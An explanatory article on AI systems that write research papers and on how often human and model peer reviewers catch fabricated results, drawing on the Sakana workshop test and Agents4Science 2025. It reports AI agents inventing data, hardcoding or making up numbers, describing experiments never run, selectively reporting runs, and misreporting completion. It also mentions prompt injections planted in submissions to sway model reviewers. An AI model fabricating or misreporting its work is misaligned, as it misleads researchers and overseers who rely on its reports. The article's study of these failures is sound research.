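# Whether peer reviewers catch fabricated results in AI-authored papers

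## AI-written papers, peer review and what counts as a fabricated result

An AI scientist system is software built on language models that plans a study, runs the experiments and writes the paper with little or no human help. Most of these systems work on machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. Some of their papers have passed peer review, in which other researchers read a manuscript and advise a conference or journal on whether to publish it. Some also report numbers that no experiment produced. Any estimate of how often reviewers notice depends heavily on what one counts as fabrication and as noticing.

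### From an idea to a paper

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, is an early and well-documented example. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes its work in four phases. First, a language model builds an archive of research ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and discards those too close to papers it finds in a literature search. In the experiment phase, the model writes code and the system runs it. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and writes a patch. After each experiment, the model takes notes in a laboratory journal. In the writing phase, it fills in a blank conference template section by section, using the journal and the plots for the results section. Finally, a model reviewer (a language model prompted to act as a human referee) reviews and scores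 the manuscript.

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built Jr. AI Scientist at the University of Tokyo and describe it in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. The system starts from one published paper and its code. A coding agent implements an idea for improving on that paper, then revises the implementation for up to 50 rounds, until its score beats the original. It then runs ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time. The system labels a program "Non-Buggy" if it runs and produces a result file. That test catches crashes, but a program that writes a made-up accuracy into the file would also pass.

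An invented number can enter at any of these handovers, beginning with the data. When a dataset is missing or slow to use, a coding agent may generate one. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two open-source systems a classification task in which they had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that no method should score much above 80% or 70%. The second version of the AI Scientist reported 100% in three of its 20 runs, though it had not used the test answers. In these runs and a few others, it had cut down the supplied dataset or made a new one, and the finished papers sometimes left this out.

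In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues checked 144 AI-written papers against their code and sorted the fabrications by whether the mismatch lay in the data, the experiment or the reported number. Mock data accounted for 65% of the data mismatches. Simulated or hardcoded values accounted for 45% of the experiment mismatches, by far the largest group. A hardcoded value is typed into the code where the program should have computed it. For instance, an evaluation script might set the success rate to 0.85 and add a little random noise. In 86% of the reported-number mismatches, the number conflicted with the stored logs or result files. One paper by FARS, a fully automated research system, reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, while the results file held 2.2.

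Errors of that last kind can arise even when the research is sound. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) tested the writing step separately by giving writing agents an overview of a piece of research to write up. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the writer, the average hallucination score over 12 papers was 9.8 with the standard overview and 2.3 with a longer one. Models seem to add more unsupported detail when they are given less information.

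Frontier agents in August 2026 rarely hardcode results, but most of their papers fail an integrity check. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. A model judge then compared each submission with its code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and claims of work never done in 68. It found hardcoded results in only two. A typical case is less dramatic than outright invention. An agent running Claude Fable 5 built its completion checker from the same list as its experiment launcher, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete while four planned runs had never started.

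### What a reviewer sees

The organisers of a machine learning conference send each submission to several reviewers. On the form that Yamada and colleagues borrowed from NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, reviewers list strengths and weaknesses and give scores for soundness, presentation, contribution, the paper overall and their own confidence. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews, looks for a consensus and recommends acceptance or rejection. The score needed for acceptance depends on the venue. At ICLR 2025, one workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%.

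Peer review decisions are also noisy. In 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Their decisions agreed with a balanced accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.5 for random decisions. Balanced accuracy averages the agreement on accepted papers and on rejected papers. So a paper with a fabricated result may well be rejected for unrelated reasons.

Luo and colleagues note that journals and conferences mainly evaluate the final manuscript and only occasionally the code. Reviewers almost never see the execution logs and raw outputs, which together with the code make up a paper's artifacts. A reviewer who has only the manuscript can notice that a table contradicts the text or that a percentage is impossible, but can't distinguish a real result from a plausible number reported for a run that never happened.

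Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, links past confidence in peer review to the expertise and months of work that a plausible paper used to require. Unreliable papers existed, but the effort of writing them acted as a rough filter, and reviewers could concentrate on whether the reported work was new, important and well argued. AI has removed much of the effort of writing without a similar reduction in the effort of checking. Checking is laborious because prose hides the links between claims and evidence, and every reader has to reconstruct them. Ma's argument is about incentives and volume, and it does not show that review was ever good at catching fraud.

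Replacing the human referee with a model does not by itself help, because the model usually reads the same PDF. *FARS* (2026), which describes the system of that name, says that current automated reviewers "are not designed to detect" unverifiable results or methods that diverge from the code. Even developers with full access can struggle to detect fabrication. Miyai and colleagues list detecting fabricated descriptions among the difficulties they had with their own system.

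### Where fabrication begins and ends

A fabricated result is a reported result that the work done does not support. It may be invented, hardcoded, or taken from a different experiment than the one in the paper. The term applies regardless of intent, which cannot be determined from a results file.

Weak design, selective reporting and honest bugs are similar to fabrication but distinct from it. In weak design, the experiment ran as described and the result is real, but it does not support the conclusion. When Luo and colleagues asked a system called Agent Laboratory to choose four of 20 benchmark datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. A paper based on those four would be poor science, even though its numbers were real. Selective reporting also involves real numbers, but leaves out the less flattering ones. Luo and colleagues found that both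 systems they tested favoured runs with good test scores, even where training results were weak. An honest bug is a mistake in code that was meant to carry out the described method. It is the hardest of the three to distinguish from fabrication, because the program that ran is, strictly speaking, not the one described in the paper.

Invented citations are a separate problem from fabricated results. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a count of over 4,000 such references. A reviewer can expose one with a literature search, without code or logs, so catching fake references is weak evidence that reviewers can catch fake results.

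A study's fabrication rate depends on how it defines fabrication. Chen and colleagues judged 21.2% of 6,978 reported results fabricated, but their definition covers any discrepancy between paper and code. Wrong formulas and coding bugs make up over a quarter of their experiment category, and without them the overall rate would fall to about 17%. The available artifacts could neither confirm nor refute another 28.8% of the results, some of which may also be fabricated. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) uses an even broader definition. For some tasks, it counts undisclosed tuning on test labels as fabrication, though others would call this bad method or selective reporting.

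A narrower definition can leave almost no results that count as fabricated. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers from the *Into the Unknown* papers by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files but were reported as something else, such as a baseline's score given as the new method's or a single run given as an average. Only six were missing from the files, and some of those were values quoted from earlier literature. They reserve the word fabrication for numbers that were never produced, and conclude that they cannot prove it for any of the six. If a number from the wrong experiment counts as fabricated, the same sample holds at least 47 cases. The distinction matters little to someone relying on the paper, since the stated result is unsupported either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone building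 a detector, because one that only searches the files for the number would find it and pass it.

The fabrication rate also depends on whether it is counted by result or by paper. For FARS, Chen and colleagues put the share of individual results that are fabricated (the claim-level rate) at 0.4%, and the share of papers with at least one fabricated result (the paper-level rate) at 10%.

### Measuring a catch

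A reviewer who notices a problem may not lower the paper's score because of it, and a lower score may not lead to rejection. *BadScientist* (2025) found that AI reviewers often flagged integrity concerns about fabricated papers and recommended acceptance anyway. A paper with invented numbers can also get a low score for being dull, without any reviewer noticing the fabrication. Acceptance also means different things in different studies. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) warns that the acceptance rates in *BadScientist* come from AI reviewers, not from any conference.

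There are three standard measures of how well reviewers notice fabricated results. At a hypothetical conference, 20 of 100 submissions contain a fabricated result, and a reviewer flags 15 papers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a fabricated result | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Sound | 5 | 75 | 80 |

Recall is the share of fabrications that the reviewer finds, here 10 of 20, or 50%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 10 of 15, or 67%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound papers that the reviewer wrongly flags, here 5 of 80, or about 6%. Precision depends on how common fabrication is. If only two of the 100 papers contained it, a reviewer with the same recall and false alarm rate would catch one and wrongly flag about six, and precision would drop to roughly 14%.

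Now suppose that the conference accepts 30 papers, six of them with fabricated results. Then 20% of accepted papers contain fabrications (6 of 30), and 30% of papers with fabrications get accepted (6 of 20). Readers can use the first figure to judge how far to trust the proceedings. Organisers can use the second to judge how well review keeps fabrication out, but only by comparing it with the acceptance rate for sound papers. Here that rate is also 30% (24 of 80), so review was no more likely to reject a paper with fabrications than a sound one. If 80 of the 100 submissions had contained fabrications and the conference had still accepted 30% of each kind, the first figure would have been 80% and the second would still have been 30%.

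At Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with an AI system as primary author, Chen and colleagues found fabrications in 16 of 27 accepted papers (59.3%) and 22 of 27 rejected ones (81.5%). The share of accepted papers with fabrications is easy to confuse with the share of fabricated papers that were accepted. The second share is probably lower than the 16 of 38 in this sample, because the sample included every accepted paper with available code but only some of the rejected ones.

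### The need for a second source of truth

Recall is the share of all fabricated results that reviewers catch. It cannot be calculated from the reviews alone, so someone has to identify the fabricated results independently. One way is to plant them, so that the experimenter knows which results are fabricated, though planted fabrications may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Another is a code audit, which checks a paper's claims against its code and stored outputs.

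Audits can also be wrong. In a sample of 30 papers, human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that Chen and colleagues' tool had flagged, a precision of 98.6%. Nobody searched the same papers for fabrications the tool had missed, so its recall is unknown. Comparing reviews with such an audit therefore measures only coverage, the share of the fabrications found by the audit that the reviewers also questioned. The verdict can also depend on the auditor. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-graded 30 of the *Into the Unknown* papers with a different model as judge, 12 passed the integrity check, compared with six under the original judge. A number that can't be confirmed is not necessarily false. In their held-out sample, human annotators traced 19 of the 31 results that an automatic checker could not certify.

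Even this imperfect standard is unavailable for a paper without artifacts. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) tries to detect fabrication without them by looking for tables whose numbers fit badly with the text, and reports high detection rates with few false alarms. Those rates come from a purpose-built dataset in which the fabricated tables are known. Journal editors have no such list, so they can count the fabrications that were discovered but not all those that reviewers missed.

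## AI-written papers submitted to human reviewers at workshops and conferences

In 2025, three companies had their AI systems write papers, with varying amounts of human help, and submitted them to workshops and conferences with human reviewers. Each company had at least one paper pass peer review. Sakana AI has published the most about its test, including most of the reviews, the code and a list of errors its own researchers found. This makes its test the best case for comparing what reviewers noticed with what was wrong.

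### Three papers at an ICLR workshop

The AI Scientist-v2, the second version of Sakana's system, can start without a human-written program, unlike the first. Yamada, Lange and colleagues report in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) that they submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Workshops are smaller events that run alongside a conference and mostly take preliminary work. This one, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invites negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning.

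The ICLR leadership, the workshop organisers and a university ethics board approved the test in advance. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. They probably had only the manuscripts, since none of the seven reviews that the team later published mentions code, and the team suggested adding a code appendix to improve its best paper.

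Sakana AI's web page *The AI Scientist* (2025), which accompanies the submitted papers, lists the reviewers' scores. The team also scored the papers by workshop standards.

| Paper | Workshop reviewers (out of 10) | Sakana's team (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 6, 7, 6 | 5 |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 3 |
| Label noise | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

The paper on compositional regularisation received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's usual threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. Sakana withdrew it after the reviews, as planned, to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for AI-written work. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that the organisers therefore never made a final decision and could in theory have rejected the paper. According to Yamada and colleagues'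 March 2026 *Nature* paper, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

Nobody edited the text, code or figures of the three papers, but people chose which papers to submit. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Yamada and colleagues report that they picked one of 25 ideas, one of eight experiments and one of 24 write-ups for the successful paper. Across all three submissions, they chose from 161 ideas and 37 write-ups, though the 2025 report had put the number of ideas at about forty. For the pest paper, the team also downloaded the images by hand and cut the dataset to a tenth of its size.

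The developers selected papers partly on whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. This matters for judging what reviewers catch, because reviewers never see fabrications that the developers have already thrown out. Early versions of the system sometimes invented whole tables of ablation results when they lacked the data. Explicit instructions reduced that problem, but the system still made up details such as the hardware it had used. Despite the screening, one submitted paper reported the effect of a method that the system had never run.

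### What the reviewers noticed and what the code showed

After choosing the papers, Sakana's researchers annotated each one line by line and compared it with its code. The table lists some of the faults they found alongside the published reviews.

| Paper | Fault | Visible in the manuscript? | Raised in a published review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | Method applied to a different part of the network than described | No | No |
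| Compositional regularisation | "Unseen" test examples also in the training data | Grounds for suspicion | No |
| Compositional regularisation | Text contradicts a figure | Yes | No |
| Label noise | Reported method never run | As a missing result | Partly |
| Label noise | 85% accuracy in the text, 75% in the figure | Yes | No |
| Label noise | 100 rounds of training reported, 20 or 30 run | No | No |
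| Pest detection | "Multi-dataset training" was separate training on each dataset | Partly | Yes, as unclear |
| Pest detection | 25,126 images reported, about 2,500 used | No | No |

The successful paper is about helping a neural network generalise to new arithmetic expressions such as "3+4". The network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. The paper describes a penalty for large changes in the hidden state, computed as the average of ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖², where hₜ is the hidden state after symbol t. The penalty did not improve accuracy, so the paper reports a negative result. In the code, however, the penalty applies to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM processes it.

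The reviewer who gave this paper a 7 wrongly summarised it as penalising changes in the hidden state, but could hardly have known better because the formula in the manuscript has the same error. Yamada and colleagues treat the error as a misleading description. The paper's main finding counts as fabricated if the term covers results from an experiment other than the one described, although the cause looks more like a confusion of terms than an invention.

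The manuscript also describes the 200 test expressions as "not seen during training", but the code did not check for duplicates. When the team regenerated the data, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set, so the network could have memorised many of the answers. The true overlap may be higher, because ten digits and the two operators that the team used in its check allow at most 200 different expressions, and 1,000 random training examples would include nearly all of them. A careful reader could have suspected the overlap from the size of the dataset and the simplicity of the examples, but would have needed the code to be sure.

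Readers could spot other errors without seeing the code. An appendix figure shows a modified network reaching 100% accuracy, far above the ordinary LSTM, while the text describes the two as similar. One caption refers to accuracy where the plot shows loss, a measure of error. The bibliography credits the LSTM, which dates from 1997, to a 2016 textbook. Neither of the two published reviews mentions any of these errors. (The third reviewer did not reply when the team asked for permission to publish.) One reviewer wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should work and a test on another type of network, and the other wanted more tasks. These requests were reasonable, but in making them the reviewers took the reported results as given.

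The label noise paper contains the clearest fabricated result. It examines how wrong labels in the training data affect calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. According to the text, a standard correction called temperature scaling "provided limited improvements". The team found that the system had written code for temperature scaling but never used it. They explain that the model writing the paper had access to the experimental plans and the code, and treated that part as if it had been run.

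One reviewer came close to catching this, noting that the paper mentions temperature scaling but does not make its effect clear. Another could not connect the paper's main claim to the evidence. Any reader could have seen that the manuscript has no figure or table with temperature scaling results. But a missing result is more often a sign of careless writing than of a missing experiment, and the first reviewer, who also found broken references and unreadable figures, concluded that the paper was an unfinished draft. If the system had put a plausible number in a table, reviewers would have had much less reason to doubt the result from the manuscript alone.

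A reviewer of the pest detection paper did question its description of "multi-dataset training", asking what this could mean when the datasets had different numbers of classes. The code shows that the system had tried to train one model on all the extra datasets together, failed to get the program running, and fell back on training a separate model on each. Another reviewer gave the paper a 7 and a "yes" for scientific rigour.

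The reviewers were most useful where the writing was vague or evidence was missing. None of the published reviews identified a mismatch that only the code could reveal, and they also didn't mention several contradictions that were visible without it. This may be partly because the reviews were short and written for a workshop, and because a reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper has little reason to list every error.

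### Carl and Zochi

The startup Autoscience Institute submitted four papers by its AI system Carl to ICLR 2025 workshops, and three were accepted, according to Buntz (2025), *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*. The review was double-blind, and Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that the reviewers did not know an AI system had written the papers. In this respect the test was closer to an ordinary submission than Sakana's, whose reviewers had reason to be on guard.

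AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) reports that Carl's papers were accepted in the Tiny Papers track, which Sakana AI points out has lower requirements than most workshop tracks. According to Sakana, people wrote the related-work sections, polished the language and edited the citations and formatting. It also says that the reviewers, on average, recommended rejection, but the track accepted the papers anyway because it aims to be inclusive. Sakana is a competitor with an interest in the comparison, but it bases its account on Autoscience's own technical report and the published reviews. If this account is right, the acceptances show little about whether reviewers found the papers convincing. Autoscience later withdrew the papers from the workshops, according to ChadGPT's blog post *Meet Carl*.

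Intology's system Zochi had work accepted at a more selective venue. *Zochi (Intology)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI research systems, lists acceptances at ICLR 2025 workshops and in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, the leading conference on language processing. The accepted work comes from two projects, CS-ReFT and Tempest (also called Siege). ACL (2025) reports that the main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about 20%. Zochi's own success rate can't be calculated from the catalogue entry because it leaves out any rejected papers.

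People also did more of the work. For the workshop papers, they steered the experiments and made the figures by hand, as Yamada and colleagues note in their supplement. For the ACL paper, they verified the results before submission and handled the correspondence with reviewers, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. Verification is good scientific practice, but it makes the acceptance nearly useless as a test of whether reviewers catch fabrication, because any fabricated results may have been removed before the reviewers saw the paper.

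Intology has released code for Zochi's papers, but it is unclear whether the reviewers of Carl's or Zochi's work saw any code. It is also unclear what ACL's reviewers knew about Zochi's part in the paper.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) presents an AI system that its developers used for parts of a project on training neural networks. They checked and edited the manuscript thoroughly before submitting it to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, which accepted it as a talk. They stress that human researchers produced the paper with the system as a tool and remain responsible for its claims.

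### The dispute over workshop acceptance

In *Nature*, Yamada and colleagues call blind peer review perhaps the fairest test of an AI scientist. They liken it to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. They wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed, and left how often it could do so for later work. On this view, human selection is harmless because the system would have produced the same three papers without it, along with many others, and filtering merely saved money and reduced the reviewers' workload. The 2025 report compares the selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit.

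Sakana AI also defends its choice of workshop. It argues that the workshop's broad scope suited a system that picks its own topics, and that science needs places to publish negative results because researchers tend to report only the experiments that worked. The company presents the test as a way for researchers to study AI-written work openly, with the organisers' permission, before such papers become common.

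Critics mostly object that the workshop's standard for acceptance was low. It accepted 70% of its submissions, and Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three accepted there. Probability supports Schneider's point. If three papers each have an independent 70% chance, the probability that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Sakana's acceptance rate of one in three is below the workshop's average, although three papers are too few for the difference to mean much. Maria Liakata, who works on language processing at Queen Mary University of London, saw no real novelty in the approach and expects more from systems that let people scrutinise the work as it progresses.

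Sakana's team judged that none of its papers met the standard of the main ICLR conference, and Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers, described them as "okay but not great". Clune expects a flood of poor papers in the short term, but thinks that AI systems will eventually be far better at science than people. Scientific American reports that Sakana's system produced a passable paper within 15 hours, which Clune estimated cost around $140. In the *Nature* supplement, the team advises readers not to take the system's findings at face value and to treat its papers as hints of ideas worth pursuing.

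The two sides are therefore closer than they appear in headlines. Human reviewers can find a fully AI-written paper good enough for a workshop. Zochi's ACL paper addresses the complaint about low standards, but it is weaker evidence of autonomy because people checked its results. None of these tests put a fully automated paper through review at a selective main conference. The companies also have a commercial reason to present acceptance as a milestone. Autoscience, which promotes Carl as the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research, raised $14 million in early 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*).

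### Why the tests give no catch rate

Estimating how often reviewers catch fabrications requires many known cases, and Sakana's test has one clear case, a paper that described temperature scaling that wasn't used. Reviewers rejected that paper and partly noticed the problem, which could count as a catch or a miss. A single case is compatible with almost any underlying catch rate.

The team chose which of the 37 write-ups to submit, and 34 never reached a reviewer. This selection doesn't weaken the claim that an AI system can write a passable paper, but it is a serious problem for measuring whether reviewers catch fabricated results. The team looked for working code and coherent manuscripts, so the discarded write-ups probably contained more fabrications. It is hard to say which way this biases the result, because reviewers might have caught many of those fabrications if they were crude but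 would have been more likely to miss them if they were well hidden.

Acceptance decisions are also a poor measure of whether reviewers catch fabricated results. Reviewers gave the label noise paper low scores mainly because it was unclear and unfinished, so its rejection is weak evidence that review keeps out invented results. Carl's papers were accepted even though the reviewers' average recommendation was to reject them. The Sakana paper that passed review reported a negative result, which may have drawn less scrutiny than a surprising positive one would have.

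The workshop also had no rebuttal stage, in which authors answer reviewers' questions before the final decision, so the reviewer who asked how temperature scaling had affected the results never got a reply. At a main conference the authors would have had to respond, and an honest check of the code would have shown that the experiment was never run. An AI system writing its own rebuttal, however, might have made up a number.

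## What model and human reviewers noticed at Agents4Science 2025

Sakana's test lets readers compare reviews with code for only three papers. Agents4Science 2025, the conference for papers with an AI system as primary author, reviewed 253 papers. Language models did most of the reviewing, and human experts read the papers that the models scored highest. The submissions and reviews are public, so anyone can compare what the models and the humans noticed.

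### From 315 submissions to 48 acceptances

Stanford University and the company Together AI organised Agents4Science 2025, which took place online in October. Its main purpose, according to *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), was to find out whether AI can independently produce new scientific insights. The conference excluded papers that relied heavily on laboratory experiments by people, so most results came from computer programs. *Science or Slop?* (2026) counts 247 submissions, including 171 method papers, 46 analyses and only six surveys. Nearly all the submissions probably reported results that could have been fabricated.

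*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account of the review process. The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 without review for being incomplete. Three model reviewers (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) each scored the remaining 253 from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), following the NeurIPS 2025 guidelines. A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more, without seeing the model reviews. The organisers considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the 253 reviewed.

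This means that 174 papers, over two thirds of the total, never reached a human expert. The final stage removed another 31.

### Three reviewers with different standards

Before the conference, the organisers calibrated the model reviewers on anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and ICLR 2025, for which they had the human scores and final decisions. They repeatedly revised the instructions to make the models' scores correlate more closely with the average human scores. All three models then used the same prompt. Miyai and colleagues describe the calibration slightly differently, saying that the organisers showed the models sample reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025.

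Either way, the models were calibrated to match the judgement of ordinary referees. The referees' scores reflect only what they noticed, so the calibration did not train the models to detect fabrication. If an invented number had fooled an ICLR referee, the models would have been calibrated to match the resulting high score.

Correlation also doesn't measure how generous a reviewer is. If one reviewer gives every paper two points more than another, their scores correlate perfectly. The three models had very different standards.

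| Model reviewer | Mean score (253 papers) | Mean absolute difference from the human score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The average correlation between pairs of models' scores was 0.48, so one model's scores account for roughly a quarter of the variation in another's (0.48² ≈ 0.23). GPT models helped to write 62.5% of the accepted papers, but GPT-5 was the harshest reviewer, so the average scores show no obvious sign that it favoured papers written with GPT models.

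Gemini's leniency mattered because a paper needed a fixed average of at least 4 across the three models to reach a human expert. If Gemini gave it a 6, both other models could give it a 3, a borderline reject, and the paper would still pass. It could also pass with a 2 from GPT-5, a 4 from Claude and a 6 from Gemini. The mean score across all submissions was about 3.2, and it would have been about 2.65 if Gemini had been as strict as the average of the other two, so its leniency had about the same effect as lowering the required average by half a point.

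Averaging review scores makes fabrication harder to catch, even when all the reviewers are equally strict. If one reviewer spots an impossible number and gives the paper a 2, two favourable reviews do not refute that finding, yet it counts as only one opinion out of three in the average.

The human experts seem to have scored the shortlisted papers much lower than Gemini did. The scores differed by 2.73 points on average and the scale stops at 6, so if Gemini almost always gave the higher score, the experts' average was at most about 3.3. However, the experts read only papers that the models had already scored highly. This selection favors papers that the models overrated, which probably widens the gap. Nobody knows how the experts would have scored the other 174 papers, or whether they would have noticed different faults in them.

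### Contradictions, gaps and praise

Some of the model reviews that Bianchi and colleagues quote found real errors. In one medical paper, all three models noticed that the abstract did not match the content. One review pointed out that the paper contained conflicting claims about which biomarker, SV2A or GRIN2A, best predicted patients' outcomes, and that some figure captions contained impossible numbers. In another paper, a model noticed that R², the share of the variation in the data that a statistical model explains, was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Both values are tiny, but the first is about three times the second.

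All of these faults are visible in the manuscript. But a reader can't tell from a contradiction alone which number is wrong, and a typing error, a leftover from an earlier run and an invented value can look the same.

Models and humans sometimes made the same criticism. A model reviewer and a human expert both objected that one study covered only two overlapping lines in off-peak conditions and simplified demand. The criticism is a fair one about the paper's scope, and it would still apply if every number were genuine.

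Gemini called a paper on generating human-like text "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful", but a human expert noticed that the analysis did not fully cover the paper's three datasets. The expert suspected either that some experiments were unfinished or that "only the positive results were cherry-picked for presentation". No other quoted review comes as close to questioning whether the reported work was done. However, the expert was inferring this from a gap in the manuscript, and the conference had no rebuttal stage in which the authors could respond.

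Praise from experts is also hard to interpret, because an expert could equally praise a paper whose numbers were plausible but invented. An economics professor who reviewed a simulation of job markets wrote that "the results are well supported". Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* quotes a Nobel laureate in economics calling an AI-led paper "technically very well done".

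The organisers chose these examples as illustrations and did not count how often reviewers found each kind of fault, so the examples don't provide a catch rate. The three models also date from 2025, and newer ones may read more carefully.

### Automatic checks for references and hidden instructions

The organisers used a program to check for invented references instead of relying on reviewers to find them. It extracted the title and other details of each reference and searched the web for a match. When it found none, it flagged the reference and posted a notice on OpenReview, the website that hosts the papers and reviews. Of the 253 submissions, 111 (about 44%) had no suspect references and 142 had at least one.

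A flagged reference may still be real, since a web search can miss an obscure source. The search can also match a reference to a real source that is irrelevant. Miyai and colleagues found no made-up references in three papers written by their system, but they found many irrelevant ones. One of the papers cites an article on nonlinear quantile estimation to support a technique for generating artificial outliers in image recognition.

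A second program scanned the submissions for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a paper to manipulate the model reviewers. It found them in two papers, and the conference accepted neither.

### What authors disclosed

Authors had to complete two checklists. One came from NeurIPS and covered methods and ethics. On the other, they graded AI's share of the work from A (at least 95% human) to D (at least 95% AI) for each stage, which were developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiments, analysing the data and writing the paper.

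The most common pattern was a D at every stage, which authors reported for 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. These shares imply that the conference accepted about 12% of the fully AI-driven papers and about 21% of the rest. Bianchi and colleagues infer that better work tended to involve more human input. People may have removed errors before submission, but they may also have chosen more interesting questions or written more clearly, so the difference is weak evidence about whether review kept out fabricated results. The gap almost disappears for the broader group of papers with a C or D at every stage, meaning that AI did most of the work throughout. This group made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

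The organisers also asked about the AI models' limitations, and authors reported invented references, faulty code and claims that went beyond the evidence. Some had evidently caught such problems themselves, which left fewer for the reviewers to find.

These authors also had more reason to expect scrutiny than someone who passes off an AI-written paper as their own at an ordinary conference. They had to declare their use of AI, the conference made submissions and reviews public, and Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* links many papers to an automated audit of their code. The Agents4Science papers may contain fewer crude fabrications as a result, although an experimental venue with little prestige could also have attracted careless work.

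### Three rejected papers by Jr. AI Scientist

Two teams have published the reviews they received, along with an account of what went wrong in their own research. Miyai and colleagues submitted three papers written by their system, Jr. AI Scientist, each of which extends a published method (LoCoOp, GL-MCM or Min-K%++). *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes one accepted paper, "The Consistency Confound".

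| Submission | Model scores | Average | Human score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp extension | 3, 5, 3 | 3.67 | None | Rejected |
| GL-MCM extension | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | None | Rejected |
| Min-K%++ extension | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | None | Rejected |
| "The Consistency Confound" | 4, 6, 4 | 4.67 | 4 | Accepted |

The LoCoOp paper would have gone to a human expert if its most generous reviewer had scored it one point higher. That reviewer praised a "comprehensive and rigorous evaluation" with strong baselines, while another complained that it had few baselines and a single run. The models also disagreed about things they could have checked in the text. One found errors in the formulas of the Min-K%++ paper, and another called its mathematics correct.

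Most of the criticism in the nine reviews was about small improvements, limited novelty and too few experiments. Seven of the nine objected to missing error bars, repeated runs or significance tests. Only one expressed any doubt about whether the results were real. It said the AI-generated nature of the LoCoOp paper "raises questions about the validity of experimental claims", but did not point to a particular result.

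The team itself found more serious problems when it compared newer versions of its papers with the code and result files. The conference's reviewers saw earlier versions, so it is unclear exactly how many of these problems they missed. The newer papers describe several experiments that were never run. Miyai and colleagues note that such fabrications tend to appear in the ablations and secondary analyses rather than the main results, so even human reviewers may overlook them.

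The GL-MCM paper allows the closest comparison, because its main results are the same in both versions. The method decides whether an image belongs to any of a set of known categories. Reviewers of the submitted version complained that the team had tested it on only 100 to 500 images. The newer version mentions a validation set of 50,000 images but doesn't say that the experiment used only a subset. A reviewer of that version would have had much less reason to raise the small sample, the study's most obvious weakness.

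One reviewer also noticed that the submitted paper claimed "consistent improvements" although one measure had got worse on one of the datasets. The newer version repeats the claim, which a reader can still refute from the table. The newer version also compares the full method with one "without spatial correlation" and reports identical scores for both. The scores match because the code never used spatial correlation, but the paper presents the match as an interesting finding. An attentive reader might wonder about the identical scores but would need the code to explain them.

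The newer LoCoOp paper includes what reviewers of the earlier, submitted version had asked for: averages over three runs, significance tests and confidence intervals for all four datasets. According to the team's margin notes, the experiment ran only once. The paper also says that the method learned from 16 images per category, when it had used one. Reviewers could see that the submitted version had no error bars, but they would have had no way to tell that the system had made up the plausible ones in the newer version.

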